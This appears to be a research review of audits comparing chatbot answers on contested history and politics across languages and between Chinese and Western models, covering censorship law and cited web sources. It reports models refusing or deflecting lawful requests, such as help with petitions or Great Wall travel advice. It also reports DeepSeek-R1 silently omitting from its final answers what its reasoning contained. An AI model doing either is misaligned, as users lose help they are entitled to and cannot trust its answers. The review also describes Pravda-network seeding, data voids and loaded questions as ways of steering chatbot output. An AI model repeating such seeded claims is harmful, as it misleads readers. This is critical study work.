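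Qwen1.5 7B, a small Chinese model, gave different answers about the "comfort women" dispute in different languages, but the differences changed with the form of the question. When Kim and Kim asked for its view of the dispute, its answers favored Korea in Korean, Japan in Japanese, and neither in Chinese or English, as if it were telling each public what its government would like. When they made it choose between the two countries, it chose Korea in all four languages. When they asked whether a statement was true or false, its answers favored Japan in Korean, Chinese and Japanese. Each model answered each question only once, so it is hard to say which of these patterns would recur if the test were repeated.

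Across the five models, questions in Korean drew pro-Korean answers fairly often, while questions in Japanese rarely drew pro-Japanese ones. For these disputes, the choice of model affected the answers more than the language of the question did.

The scoring also mixes questions about territorial disputes with questions about documented events. Sorting answers about islands into Chinese, Japanese and neutral makes sense. But the coercion of the "comfort women" is documented, and an accurate answer about it could count as "aligned with Korea".

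### Famine and genocide

*From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) audited five models on four mass atrocities: the Holocaust, the Cambodian genocide, the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda, and the Holodomor, the famine that killed millions in Soviet Ukraine in 1932–33. Specialists wrote nine questions on each, mostly about denialist claims, such as whether the West had invented the Holodomor to make Ukrainians hate Russians. In November 2024 the researchers asked the models these questions in English and in one other language per case, requesting a yes or no with a justification.

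Of 370 answers, 37 were wrong. Twenty of these concerned Cambodia, 18 of them in Khmer, while only five concerned the Holocaust and two the Holodomor. In Khmer, Meta's Llama blamed the genocide in Cambodia on the Vietnamese, using a derogatory word for them. Mixtral, a French model, mostly failed to produce a usable answer in Khmer, and once replied only "Angkor Wat". When the researchers repeated the audit four months later, 96.2% of the yes-or-no answers were the same, and several of Mixtral's Khmer answers had become correct.

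Scarce text is a likely reason for the models' poorer results in Khmer, which makes up about 0.12% of web content. But Ukrainian makes up only 0.44%, and the models did about as well in Ukrainian as in English. It is also unclear whether the mistakes about Cambodia came from a government. Ulloa and colleagues trace the claims about Vietnam to the Cambodian opposition and the Khmer Rouge. They find another distortion, which blames the killings on a "bad faction", among the government, the opposition and former Khmer Rouge.

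The choice of languages limits what the audit can show about state influence. The Russian government rejects the description of the Holodomor as genocide, but the researchers did not ask about it in Russian. Their good result in Ukrainian is weak evidence of what a Russian speaker would read.

Some of the 37 errors are also doubtful. Llama and Mixtral agreed in English that "genocide" accurately describes the killing of Jews in Europe in 1930–1950, then answered no in German. Their justifications make this gap between languages less alarming than a yes-or-no score suggests. Llama objected to the dates, and Mixtral seemed to be drawing a distinction between German terms. The answer key printed in the preprint also gives "no" as the correct answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, although Ulloa and colleagues themselves note that the tribunal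 in Cambodia found that they did. This may be only a misprint, since just two English answers about Cambodia were counted as wrong.

### The war in Ukraine

For *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024), Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues asked three chatbots with web search 28 questions about common Kremlin claims. They asked the questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, first in October 2023 and again in May 2024. Two people scored each answer against an expert baseline. The table gives the share of fully accurate answers in the second round.

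| Chatbot, May 2024 | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 96% | 89% | 82% |
| Google Gemini | 75% | 61% | 25% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 64% | 54% | 57% |

All three did best in English, but Russian was not always worst. The results also changed quickly. Perplexity rose from 4% to 82% in Russian within seven months, mainly because in 2023 it could barely produce Russian text. Google's chatbot fell from 56% to 25% when the company replaced Bard with Gemini.

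A low score can mean that a chatbot gave a false answer, an evasive one or none at all. Gemini gave no relevant answer to 29% of the Russian questions. It failed to answer in all three languages whether Putin was responsible for war crimes, so the language of the question did not explain that failure. In 2023 Bard, answering in Russian, rejected the claim that Ukraine's Azov regiment consisted only of Nazis, but in 2024 Gemini often replied to this and similar questions that a definite answer was impossible.

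The most telling difference was in how often Gemini rebutted the Kremlin's version. Gemini mentioned that version in 45% of its answers in each language. When it did, it included a rebuttal every time in Ukrainian but only 44% of the time in Russian. Each rebuttal rate is based on roughly ten answers, and the researchers asked each question only once per round, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, counting only mentions of the Kremlin's version would not have shown this difference.

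The baseline answers are themselves positions on contested history. Makhortykh and colleagues expected chatbots to say that the war in Ukraine began in 2014, and marked an answer that gave only 2022 as false. There is a good case for 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in the east. But many people use "the war in Ukraine" to mean the full-scale invasion, and an answer based on that meaning is hardly Kremlin disinformation. The experts also required chatbots to answer "no" when asked whether the earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine was a civil war, though that dispute is partly about how to classify known events.

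### False claims in Mandarin and English

The best-known recent comparison is NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, July 2026), which tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that served Beijing's interests, five about Taiwan and five about the West. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. These figures combine neutral questions with leading ones that assume the claim is true, so they do not show how often chatbots repeat the claims in response to neutral questions alone.

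One of the claims was that millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. When asked about it neutrally in English, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence for it. In Mandarin, it answered yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Unlike the answers about Crimea, these differ on a matter of fact, and only one of them is right.

Lin and Blachez also counted stock phrases from Chinese officials and state media, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China". These appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones. This is arguably the more relevant result on Taiwan's status, because an answer can adopt one side's wording without stating anything a fact-checker could call false.

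The audit is small, with 20 neutral or leading prompts per chatbot in each language, so a single answer moves a chatbot's score by five percentage points. Meta's chatbot, which had the widest relative gap, gave two false answers in English and five in Mandarin. The overall difference is about 20 answers out of 220 in each language, and all the answers concern the same ten claims. Three of the chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi, did worse in English. The systems tested include Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were old by the summer of 2026.

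In an earlier NewsGuard audit of ten chatbots in seven languages, *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) report failure rates of 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in both English and German, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. The audit counted both false claims and non-answers as failures, so a chatbot that declined to discuss a rumour scored as badly as one that repeated it. Failure rates also corresponded only loosely to state control of the media. Spanish had the third-highest rate, although most of the some twenty Spanish-speaking countries have a fairly free press, and chatbots failed less often in French than in English.

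NewsGuard picks claims it already knows are false and circulating, which is a sensible way to find weak points but a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users meet falsehoods. It also sells data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need better information about sources. Another of its reports, from March 2025, covered chatbots and pro-Kremlin websites and put the rate of repetition at 33%. Alyukov and colleagues objected that NewsGuard had not published its full prompts or scoring scheme, had used obscure questions, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with answers that repeated it. In their own test of 416 English answers from four chatbots, only 5% supported a false claim. The two sets of questions overlap only partly, so the lower figure does not refute the higher one, but the gap shows how much the results depend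 on the choice of claims and the scoring rules.

### Nordic history in three languages

Between August 2025 and January 2026, Pelevina and Mervaala questioned ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral's chatbot in Finnish, Swedish and English about colonialism in the Nordic region, Finland's accession to NATO, and the record of the oil and forestry industries. They read the answers closely to see whose version of the past each one gave, without scoring them against an answer key, and revised their questions along the way to draw out competing versions. This method can catch omissions that a yes-or-no score would miss, but it doesn't measure how often a pattern occurs, and other readers might notice different things.

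The chatbots' answers differed in some ways between languages, but the wording of the question seems to have mattered more. Asked how NATO's presence undermines the security of Indigenous peoples, all three chatbots produced criticisms. Asked how it improves that security, ChatGPT and Mistral's chatbot described benefits in language close to NATO's own.

The answers included several governments' accounts. DeepSeek at times called NATO's growth in the region "a strategic move by the United States and its Western allies", and occasionally switched into Chinese to state Beijing's position. At other times it used Finnish official terms such as "Russian aggression". ChatGPT gave one side of a current debate about Finnish history when it described Finland's membership as a "natural continuation, not a sudden change of plans", but it also presented the opposite view, that membership was an abrupt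 break.

The clearest pattern was that the perspective of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of the far north, was nearly absent unless a question mentioned Indigenous peoples. This was true even of most answers about colonialism, although the chatbots acknowledged that the Nordic states had colonised Sámi lands and tried to assimilate the Sámi. The pattern could have arisen without any government arranging it, because official and corporate sources about Norway's oil industry are much more plentiful than Sámi sources.

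### Why the language changes the answer

If a chatbot's answers differ between languages, that difference alone is not enough to identify the cause. The cause may be the local press, what ordinary people write, the web pages the chatbot retrieved, a safety rule that works unevenly across languages, or a mistranslated word.

Guey and colleagues' study of inventions comes closest to separating some of these. In June 2026 they asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages, five times per question, and collected about 75,900 answers. The stakes are lower than in the dispute over the Nanjing Massacre, but governments have taken sides. The Soviet Union campaigned to have Alexander Popov recognised as the inventor of radio, and Russia still celebrates an annual Radio Day. In 2002 the US House of Representatives honoured Antonio Meucci's claim to the telephone.

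When asked about radio, the models named Popov in 85% of Russian answers and 48% of answers in the other eleven languages combined. Guglielmo Marconi appeared nearly everywhere. The models rarely presented a single inventor as settled fact in any language, and they almost never refused to answer, so this gap too is a difference in emphasis. Across all the disputes, asking in the language of a claimant's country raised the odds that the model would name that claimant by about 80%, after adjustment for answer length and other factors.

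To see whether official promotion mattered, Guey and colleagues counted up to eight forms of commemoration for each inventor, such as holidays, banknotes and statues. The effect of language was stronger for inventors with more of them but did not require them. Choe Yun-ui, a Korean claimant to movable-type printing with no recorded commemoration, still gained 11 percentage points in Korean. The length of an inventor's Wikipedia article in each language explained almost none of the effect. Guey and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the wider body of writing in each language, which they could not measure. They also could not separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's, because the models replied in the user's language 99.2% of the time. They propose an experiment that varies the question's language while holding the answer's language fixed.

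A shared language can spread one country's version of the past to another without government involvement. The models named the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont in 81% of answers about the aeroplane in Portuguese, against 66% in other languages, and a pupil in Lisbon who asks in Portuguese gets the same emphasis as one in São Paulo. But neither this audit nor the others included ordinary users. Researchers designed the questions, and either they or a judge model assessed the answers. Someone who asks in only one language doesn't see the difference, and may already agree with the answer, doubt it, or soon forget it.

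## Audits of models built under different governments

Auditors can also put the same question to models built in China and models built in the United States or Europe. This comparison is relevant to the most direct route of influence, a government's legal power over a developer. But Chinese and American models also differ in their training text and in what their developers hope to sell, so different answers alone do not show the effect of a law.

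Most of these audits concern China, because its government has written rules for chatbot answers and foreign companies can download leading Chinese models and build on them. The questions are mainly about dissidents, Xinjiang, Taiwan and the political system, with only a few about earlier events.

### What Chinese law requires of an answer

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the politically relevant articles. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. The last of these bans is broad enough to cover an accurate account of the famine during the Great Leap Forward. Under Article 17, a provider whose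 service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Article 21 sets penalties under existing laws.

The registration procedure puts these principles into practice. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reports that a company must submit its guidelines for vetting training data, its list of test questions, and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that trigger an incomplete answer. They wrote the report for the China Media Project with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, a government body that counters foreign influence operations.

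In May 2025 a standards committee under the CAC added 31 criteria for a model's outputs. Its sample test questions, which the committee seems to have written, show that it treats some discussion of history and politics as a safety matter. One is about how academic research invokes "historical traumatic memories" to spread ethnic hate speech. Another, about promoting democracy in Taiwan, is listed under separatism. Companies keep their own keyword lists secret, so outsiders cannot check which historical events are on them.

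Enforcement also increased in 2025, when the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology" from April to July. According to the CAC, as quoted by Pan and Xu, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies became better at blocking politically sensitive content.

Developers also have a commercial reason to teach their models official doctrine. China Media Project (2025) found that C-Eval, a Chinese test for comparing models, includes multiple-choice questions from a compulsory university course on ideology and morals. A model scores higher if it has learned the expected answers about Mao Zedong Thought.

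### Refusals, vanishing answers and official wording

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom group, tested the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen in 2025 for its *Controlling information in the age of AI*. The testers set each account's location to New York and its language to simplified Chinese, then entered more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. RSF campaigns against Chinese censorship and gives striking examples rather than rates, so its test is better evidence of how the chatbots restrict answers than of how often they do so.

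The most obvious form is refusal. None of the three would give any information about Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. A user who is refused can at least see that something is missing.

Sometimes the answer disappears while the user is reading it. When RSF asked DeepSeek to list China's Nobel laureates, it named several scientists, but the whole answer vanished as the chatbot began to write "Liu". Pan and Xu found that some prompts made Ernie suggest a change of subject and erase the conversation from the user's history.

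Other answers are fluent and complete but use the government's wording. Qwen's answer to RSF described reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation" and the sites as "education and vocational training centres". China Media Project (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 how many children had died in badly built schools in the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake and found official framing in its answer. At the time, the authorities insisted that the disaster was natural and unavoidable, and suppressed the phrase "man-made disaster".

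Silent omission is the hardest form of suppression to notice. DeepSeek-R1 generates a long passage of reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare the two. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model rarely refused outright, but that its final answers on sensitive topics often left out or reframed what the reasoning contained. Gaps in the training text cannot explain these omissions, because the information appeared in the reasoning.

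False answers are harder to classify than refusals. One Chinese model told Pan and Xu that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. That answer keeps the truth from the user as well as a refusal would, but the model might have invented it because it had seen little text about Liu.

### The downloadable model and the hosted app

DeepSeek, Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot AI publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can run them on their own computers. The companies' own apps add filters, standing instructions and often web search. A filter affects only people who use the company's service, but a restriction trained into the weights is present in every copy of the model, including those run elsewhere.

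DeepSeek's answers disappeared after the model had begun to write the forbidden name, which suggests that a filter removed them. The model's weights also carry restrictions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its output.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also tested the weights of DeepSeek's models. It reported in September 2025 that they echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The underlying rates were modest. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 followed misleading party talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn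 Researchers*).

CAISI has a clear interest in the result. It produced the report under a White House plan to secure American leadership in AI, and its announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that the report shows "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to seek independent confirmation of the numbers, but not to dismiss them.

CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions and found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These differences complicate a simple warning about Chinese AI. CAISI's 2026 evaluations of two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, report no comparable score.

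RSF, by contrast, found that questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same results as questions in Mandarin. RSF used the hosted apps, while CAISI ran the models on its own servers. The difference could come from filters in the apps that work in every language, but the two groups also tested different models with different questions.

An app can be less strict than the model it runs on. Colville and colleagues asked Kimi K2 Thinking the same questions in a downloaded version without internet access and on Moonshot's international website. The downloaded version closely followed the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website gave balanced answers on some of these topics, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it began to cite foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. Apparently, web search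 broadened the answers and a filter cut some of them off.

Foreign companies build on the downloaded version and may not notice the political claims it carries. Abeja, a Japanese company with grants from Japan's economy ministry, built a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about the Senkaku Islands, its answer acknowledged that Japan holds them. When they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, its answer presented as fact China's claim that the islands had been inalienable Chinese territory since ancient times.

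NurAI, a Malaysian assistant for Muslim users built on DeepSeek V3, was just as fragile. When testers asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave balanced information, but when they misspelled "its" as "it's", it answered that Taiwan had always been part of China. Additional training seems to have suppressed DeepSeek's original response without removing it.

Models built on Chinese ones can also reflect another government's restrictions. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen2.5. When asked in English, the model described abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen, but when asked in Arabic, it called the same information unreliable and noted that the government denied wrongdoing.

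Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including firms that had adapted Chinese models, and found none entirely free of the Chinese Communist Party's influence. They usually asked each question three times and judged the answers themselves. Their examples show that this influence can remain after a model is adapted, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user of Abeja or NurAI would encounter it.

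### Chinese and Western models side by side

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations per model, and counted the refusals. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

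The gap between Chinese and American models was smaller for completely wrong answers. Among the models Pan and Xu scored, the rate ranged from about 8% to 22% for the Chinese models and from 6% to 10% for the American ones. Most of the models date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used newer models and a tighter design. They wrote 72 requests for help with peaceful, lawful political activity, such as a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 29% of those set in invented places. The higher refusal rate was therefore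 due to the Chinese setting rather than to political content in general.

The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to organise support for the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors worried more about people acting together than about criticism. Neither finding concerns the past, however, so a model that won't help with a petition in Shanghai may still describe the 1989 protests.

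When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the models deflected in 23% of answers, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. An auditor who counts only explicit refusals would therefore underestimate the restriction in Chinese.

The audits of false claims have a similar problem of definition. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Both groups faced the same ten claims (Mediaweek, *Study*, 2026). The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots declined to answer, which NewsGuard, the auditor, counts as a failure. A refusal leaves a false belief uncorrected but does not add a new one, so the 53% figure is not the share of answers that spread propaganda. NewsGuard also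 has a commercial interest in such findings.

NewsGuard's earlier audit also mixes documented facts with an open dispute. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) includes "Taiwan is a part of China" among the false claims that five Chinese models repeated. An answer that presents this claim as settled is slanted, but it is not false in the way an invented story about a Taiwanese election is.

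Subtle slants are harder to count than refusals. In *Analysis of LLM Bias*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for them by asking DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high 1,200 open questions in three language versions. They based the questions on news stories but removed names, dates and places. A report of factory layoffs, for instance, became a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer contained Chinese state propaganda or anti-American sentiment. The researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, so they have a stake in exposing Beijing's influence.

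| Language of the question | Propaganda: DeepSeek-R1 | Propaganda: o3-mini-high | Anti-US: DeepSeek-R1 | Anti-US: o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% | 5.00% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% | 2.42% | 0% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.42% | 0% |

In simplified Chinese, DeepSeek had 24 more answers out of 1,200 flagged as propaganda than the American model, and in English it had one fewer. Huang and colleagues nonetheless call DeepSeek's rates "substantially higher". The language of the question mattered far more than the model's country of origin. The scoring was strict, since a faint trace of any one of five criteria, such as the use of slogans, was enough for a propaganda label. A human annotator who checked a sample rejected a fifth of the labels GPT-4o had given DeepSeek's answers.

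Because the questions named no events, the study can't show what either model says about Nanjing or the Korean War. It does show slant even in DeepSeek's answers about culture and tourism, some of which were also labelled propaganda, typically for giving favourable Chinese examples in reply to a general question.

### Russian, American and European models

Auditors have paid less attention to other governments. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. They distinguished hard censorship, such as refusals and error messages, from soft censorship, in which an answer leaves out or plays down key facts. They found censorship in models from every region, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience.

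Developers in Russia have reason to be cautious because Russian law penalises "false" statements about the army and about Soviet conduct in the Second World War. A restriction meant for Russians at home could also affect Russian speakers in Kazakhstan or Latvia. The results of Noels and colleagues give grounds for suspicion about the best-known Russian assistants, Yandex's Alice and Sber's GigaChat. However, those results concern questions about politicians, so they don't show how either assistant describes events such as the 1939 pact with Nazi Germany or the invasion of Ukraine.

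For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked a range of models to describe prominent political figures in the same six languages, then examined the moral judgements in the descriptions. The judgements varied with the model's region of origin and with the language used. They also differed among American models on progressive values, and between Chinese models aimed at foreign users and those aimed at domestic users.

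The title of that study suggests a firmer conclusion than the comparison supports. The descriptions show that a model's values vary with its origin, but not whether those values came from its creators' choices, the training text or a legal requirement. A model's judgement of a person, such as a warm description of a dissident, may also have little to do with how accurately it recounts a war.

The comparisons between Chinese and Western models could easily miss an American slant, because their questions mostly concern subjects on which Beijing has something to hide. For a fair counterpart, researchers would ask Chinese, European and American models about the 1953 coup in Iran, the Gulf of Tonkin incident or the case for invading Iraq, and check whether the American ones play down Washington's part. Huang and colleagues come closest to testing attitudes to the United States, but they looked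 only for hostility. They found that o3-mini-high never produced an anti-American answer, which could mean that it was fair or that it avoided criticism the United States deserved. Without a measure of pro-American framing, they could not tell which.

Liu and colleagues found that American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in American cities such as Washington and Atlanta, which represented a foreign democracy. A Chinese law cannot easily explain this pattern in American models, and no American law forbids help with a petition in Beijing. The models may have refused because of the risk to the user, or because they had learned from their training text that Chinese politics is a sensitive subject.

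These audits usually group European models with other "Western" ones, which makes it hard to tell whether the European models favour European governments' accounts. European law does restrict some statements about history, such as Holocaust denial, which Germany bans. Like Chinese rules, this ban gives developers a legal reason to control what their chatbots write about the past, although it protects a well-documented account, whereas Chinese rules can suppress one.

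### Law, training text and developers' choices

Law is the most convincing explanation for refusals by Chinese models. Training text alone is unlikely to produce the pattern that Pan and Xu found, because GPT-4o also learned from Chinese web pages yet refused none of their questions. The Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics, so they were not simply weaker or more cautious. Switching from Chinese to English also changed refusal rates much less than switching from an American to a Chinese model.

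ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the set that predates the 2023 rules, refused least. Pan and Xu treat this as only suggestive, because the model's academic origins could also explain it, and they stress that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Registration and enforcement documents strengthen the case that it did, since they show the regulator demanding the kind of blocking that the auditors observed.

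Law explains less of the favourable wording. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 5% of the simplified Chinese answers from an American model not subject to Chinese regulation were labelled as propaganda, compared with almost none of its English answers. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of censorship in the output of every model it evaluated, and warns that people in the Chinese diaspora could receive information that censors had shaped for a domestic audience. These results are consistent with evidence that state-coordinated media affects models through their training data, but they do not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies, a caveat Fortune (2026) makes about similar findings.

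In China, law and training text partly overlap as causes of what a model says, because the 2023 rules cover the data developers train on as well as the answers their models give. A Chinese model may omit an event because its developer trained it to, because its developer removed the relevant pages from the training data, or because a censor deleted those pages years earlier.

Within these limits, companies still choose how to comply. BaiChuan and Ernie were both subject to the 2023 rules, yet one refused almost twice as often as the other. Colville and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, while the later Qwen3 refused some questions that Qwen2.5 had answered.

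A company that fears punishment for blocking too little may block too much. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao. Officials are unlikely to have wanted to discourage tourists from visiting. Commercial motives may also lead a company to block less. Moonshot wants paying customers abroad, and its international website gave more balanced answers about religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy than its downloadable model did.

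## Audits of the web sources chatbots cite

Web search can fill gaps in what a model learned in training, as it apparently did on Moonshot's website, but the answer then depends on the pages the search finds. Auditors have mostly studied this using Russian outlets and recent claims about the war in Ukraine, so their results are only indirect evidence about older history.

### How a chatbot finds its pages

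A chatbot with web search usually determines on its own whether a question needs a search. When it searches, it turns the question into one or more queries, opens some of the highly ranked results, and writes its answer from them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, can draw on several related background searches, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

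The wording of a question affects which pages a chatbot finds. News organisations have widely covered and debunked the claim that American laboratories are developing biological weapons in Ukraine, so a search about it finds many pages that reject it. But if the question is whether the Pentagon supervises 13 such laboratories in Armenia, almost the only pages with those details are the ones that make the claim. The chatbot then has few other sources to draw on, a situation called a data void.

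Loaded questions can also skew a chatbot's answer. "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" assumes that Ukraine did it, and the pages that best match those words are likely to assume it too. The chatbot may also accept the assumption because the user made it. Auditors see only the question, the answer and perhaps some links, so they can seldom tell whether the chatbot took the assumption from the pages or from the user.

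Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models judged the claims better when researchers supplied selected evidence. Chatbots can also find sources in other languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots had found him debunkings that existed only in Turkish.

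### Russian state sources in five languages

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that works against extremism and authoritarianism, counted how often chatbots link to Russian state sources (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and collected 300 answers. The questions covered NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes.

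Each topic had a neutral question, a biased one and one that ISD calls malicious. On NATO, the neutral question was whether its members were divided over the war. The biased one, "Why did NATO start the war in Ukraine?", takes one side of a dispute about recent history for granted. In the malicious version, a supposed journalist asked for details of how NATO was using Ukraine to change the regime in Russia.

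Nearly 18% of the answers cited at least one source that ISD attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. The increase is consistent with loaded wording leading chatbots to different pages, but the audit used only five questions of each kind, repeated across languages and chatbots.

"State-attributed" is a broad term here. ISD borrowed its definition from the EU's diplomatic service, and it covers three kinds of publisher:

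- official channels, such as a foreign ministry's website
- media that the state funds, manages and controls editorially, such as RT and Sputnik
- channels that work under state oversight without disclosing it, which investigators have to identify from indirect evidence

The count leaves out pro-Russian influencers, although Grok, which links to individual posts on X, often cited them. It includes Russia's foreign ministry, which a chatbot might reasonably cite to explain Moscow's position.

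An answer can also cite RT to rebut it, and ISD's percentages do not separate such answers from those that accepted RT's account. Citations are more worrying when the reader can't recognise the source. When ISD asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, the chatbot cited an English RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. The link appeared among verified sources, and nothing in the site's name suggested RT.

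Gemini cited the fewest state sources, partly because it declined to answer some of the loaded questions. It also did not always link to the sources it used, which would lower its count.

The language of the question made little difference. State sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. Many of the sources cited in the Spanish and Italian answers were in English. A slant learned in pretraining tends to stay in the language of the original text, but a chatbot that searches the web can read a page in one language and answer in another. ISD did not ask questions in Russian, a language in which state outlets make up more of the available coverage.

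### The Pravda network

Only two of the links in ISD's audit led to the Pravda network, a group of websites central to the debate about seeding. The network reposts material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) describes several hundred such sites and links them to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, by NewsGuard's count, but one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project, a US group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

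NewsGuard concluded a month later that the strategy was working. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

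The Pravda network writes almost nothing itself, so a chatbot that repeats one of its stories may have found the story on RT, on social media or on the site where it first appeared. To show that the network influenced the answer, an auditor needs at least a link to one of its pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found network content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, but such examples do not show how often this happens.

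For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions in English on 22 April 2025, eight times each, from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 34 (8%) linked to the network. Copilot gave 28 of these, on four questions, and linked to the network every time on three of them. Grok gave the other six, all on one question. No answer to the three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, linked to the network.

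Only four of the 34 answers used the link to support a false claim. Most of the others included some warning, but ten presented the network's story as one side of "conflicting reports", which is a form of false balance. Gemini never linked to the network, yet it supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Whether a chatbot cites the network therefore does not establish whether it repeats the network's claims as true.

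### Why the two audits disagree

Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of answers supported a false claim, while NewsGuard found that a third did. Differences in subject matter explain only part of this gap, because five of the 13 questions Alyukov and colleagues asked came from NewsGuard's report. They also worded every question plainly and asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources, which may have prompted the chatbots to check. NewsGuard often uses harsher wording. According to a summary by BHRRC, a human rights centre, a third of the prompts in an earlier NewsGuard audit of Russian claims came from a "malign actor" who openly wanted disinformation.

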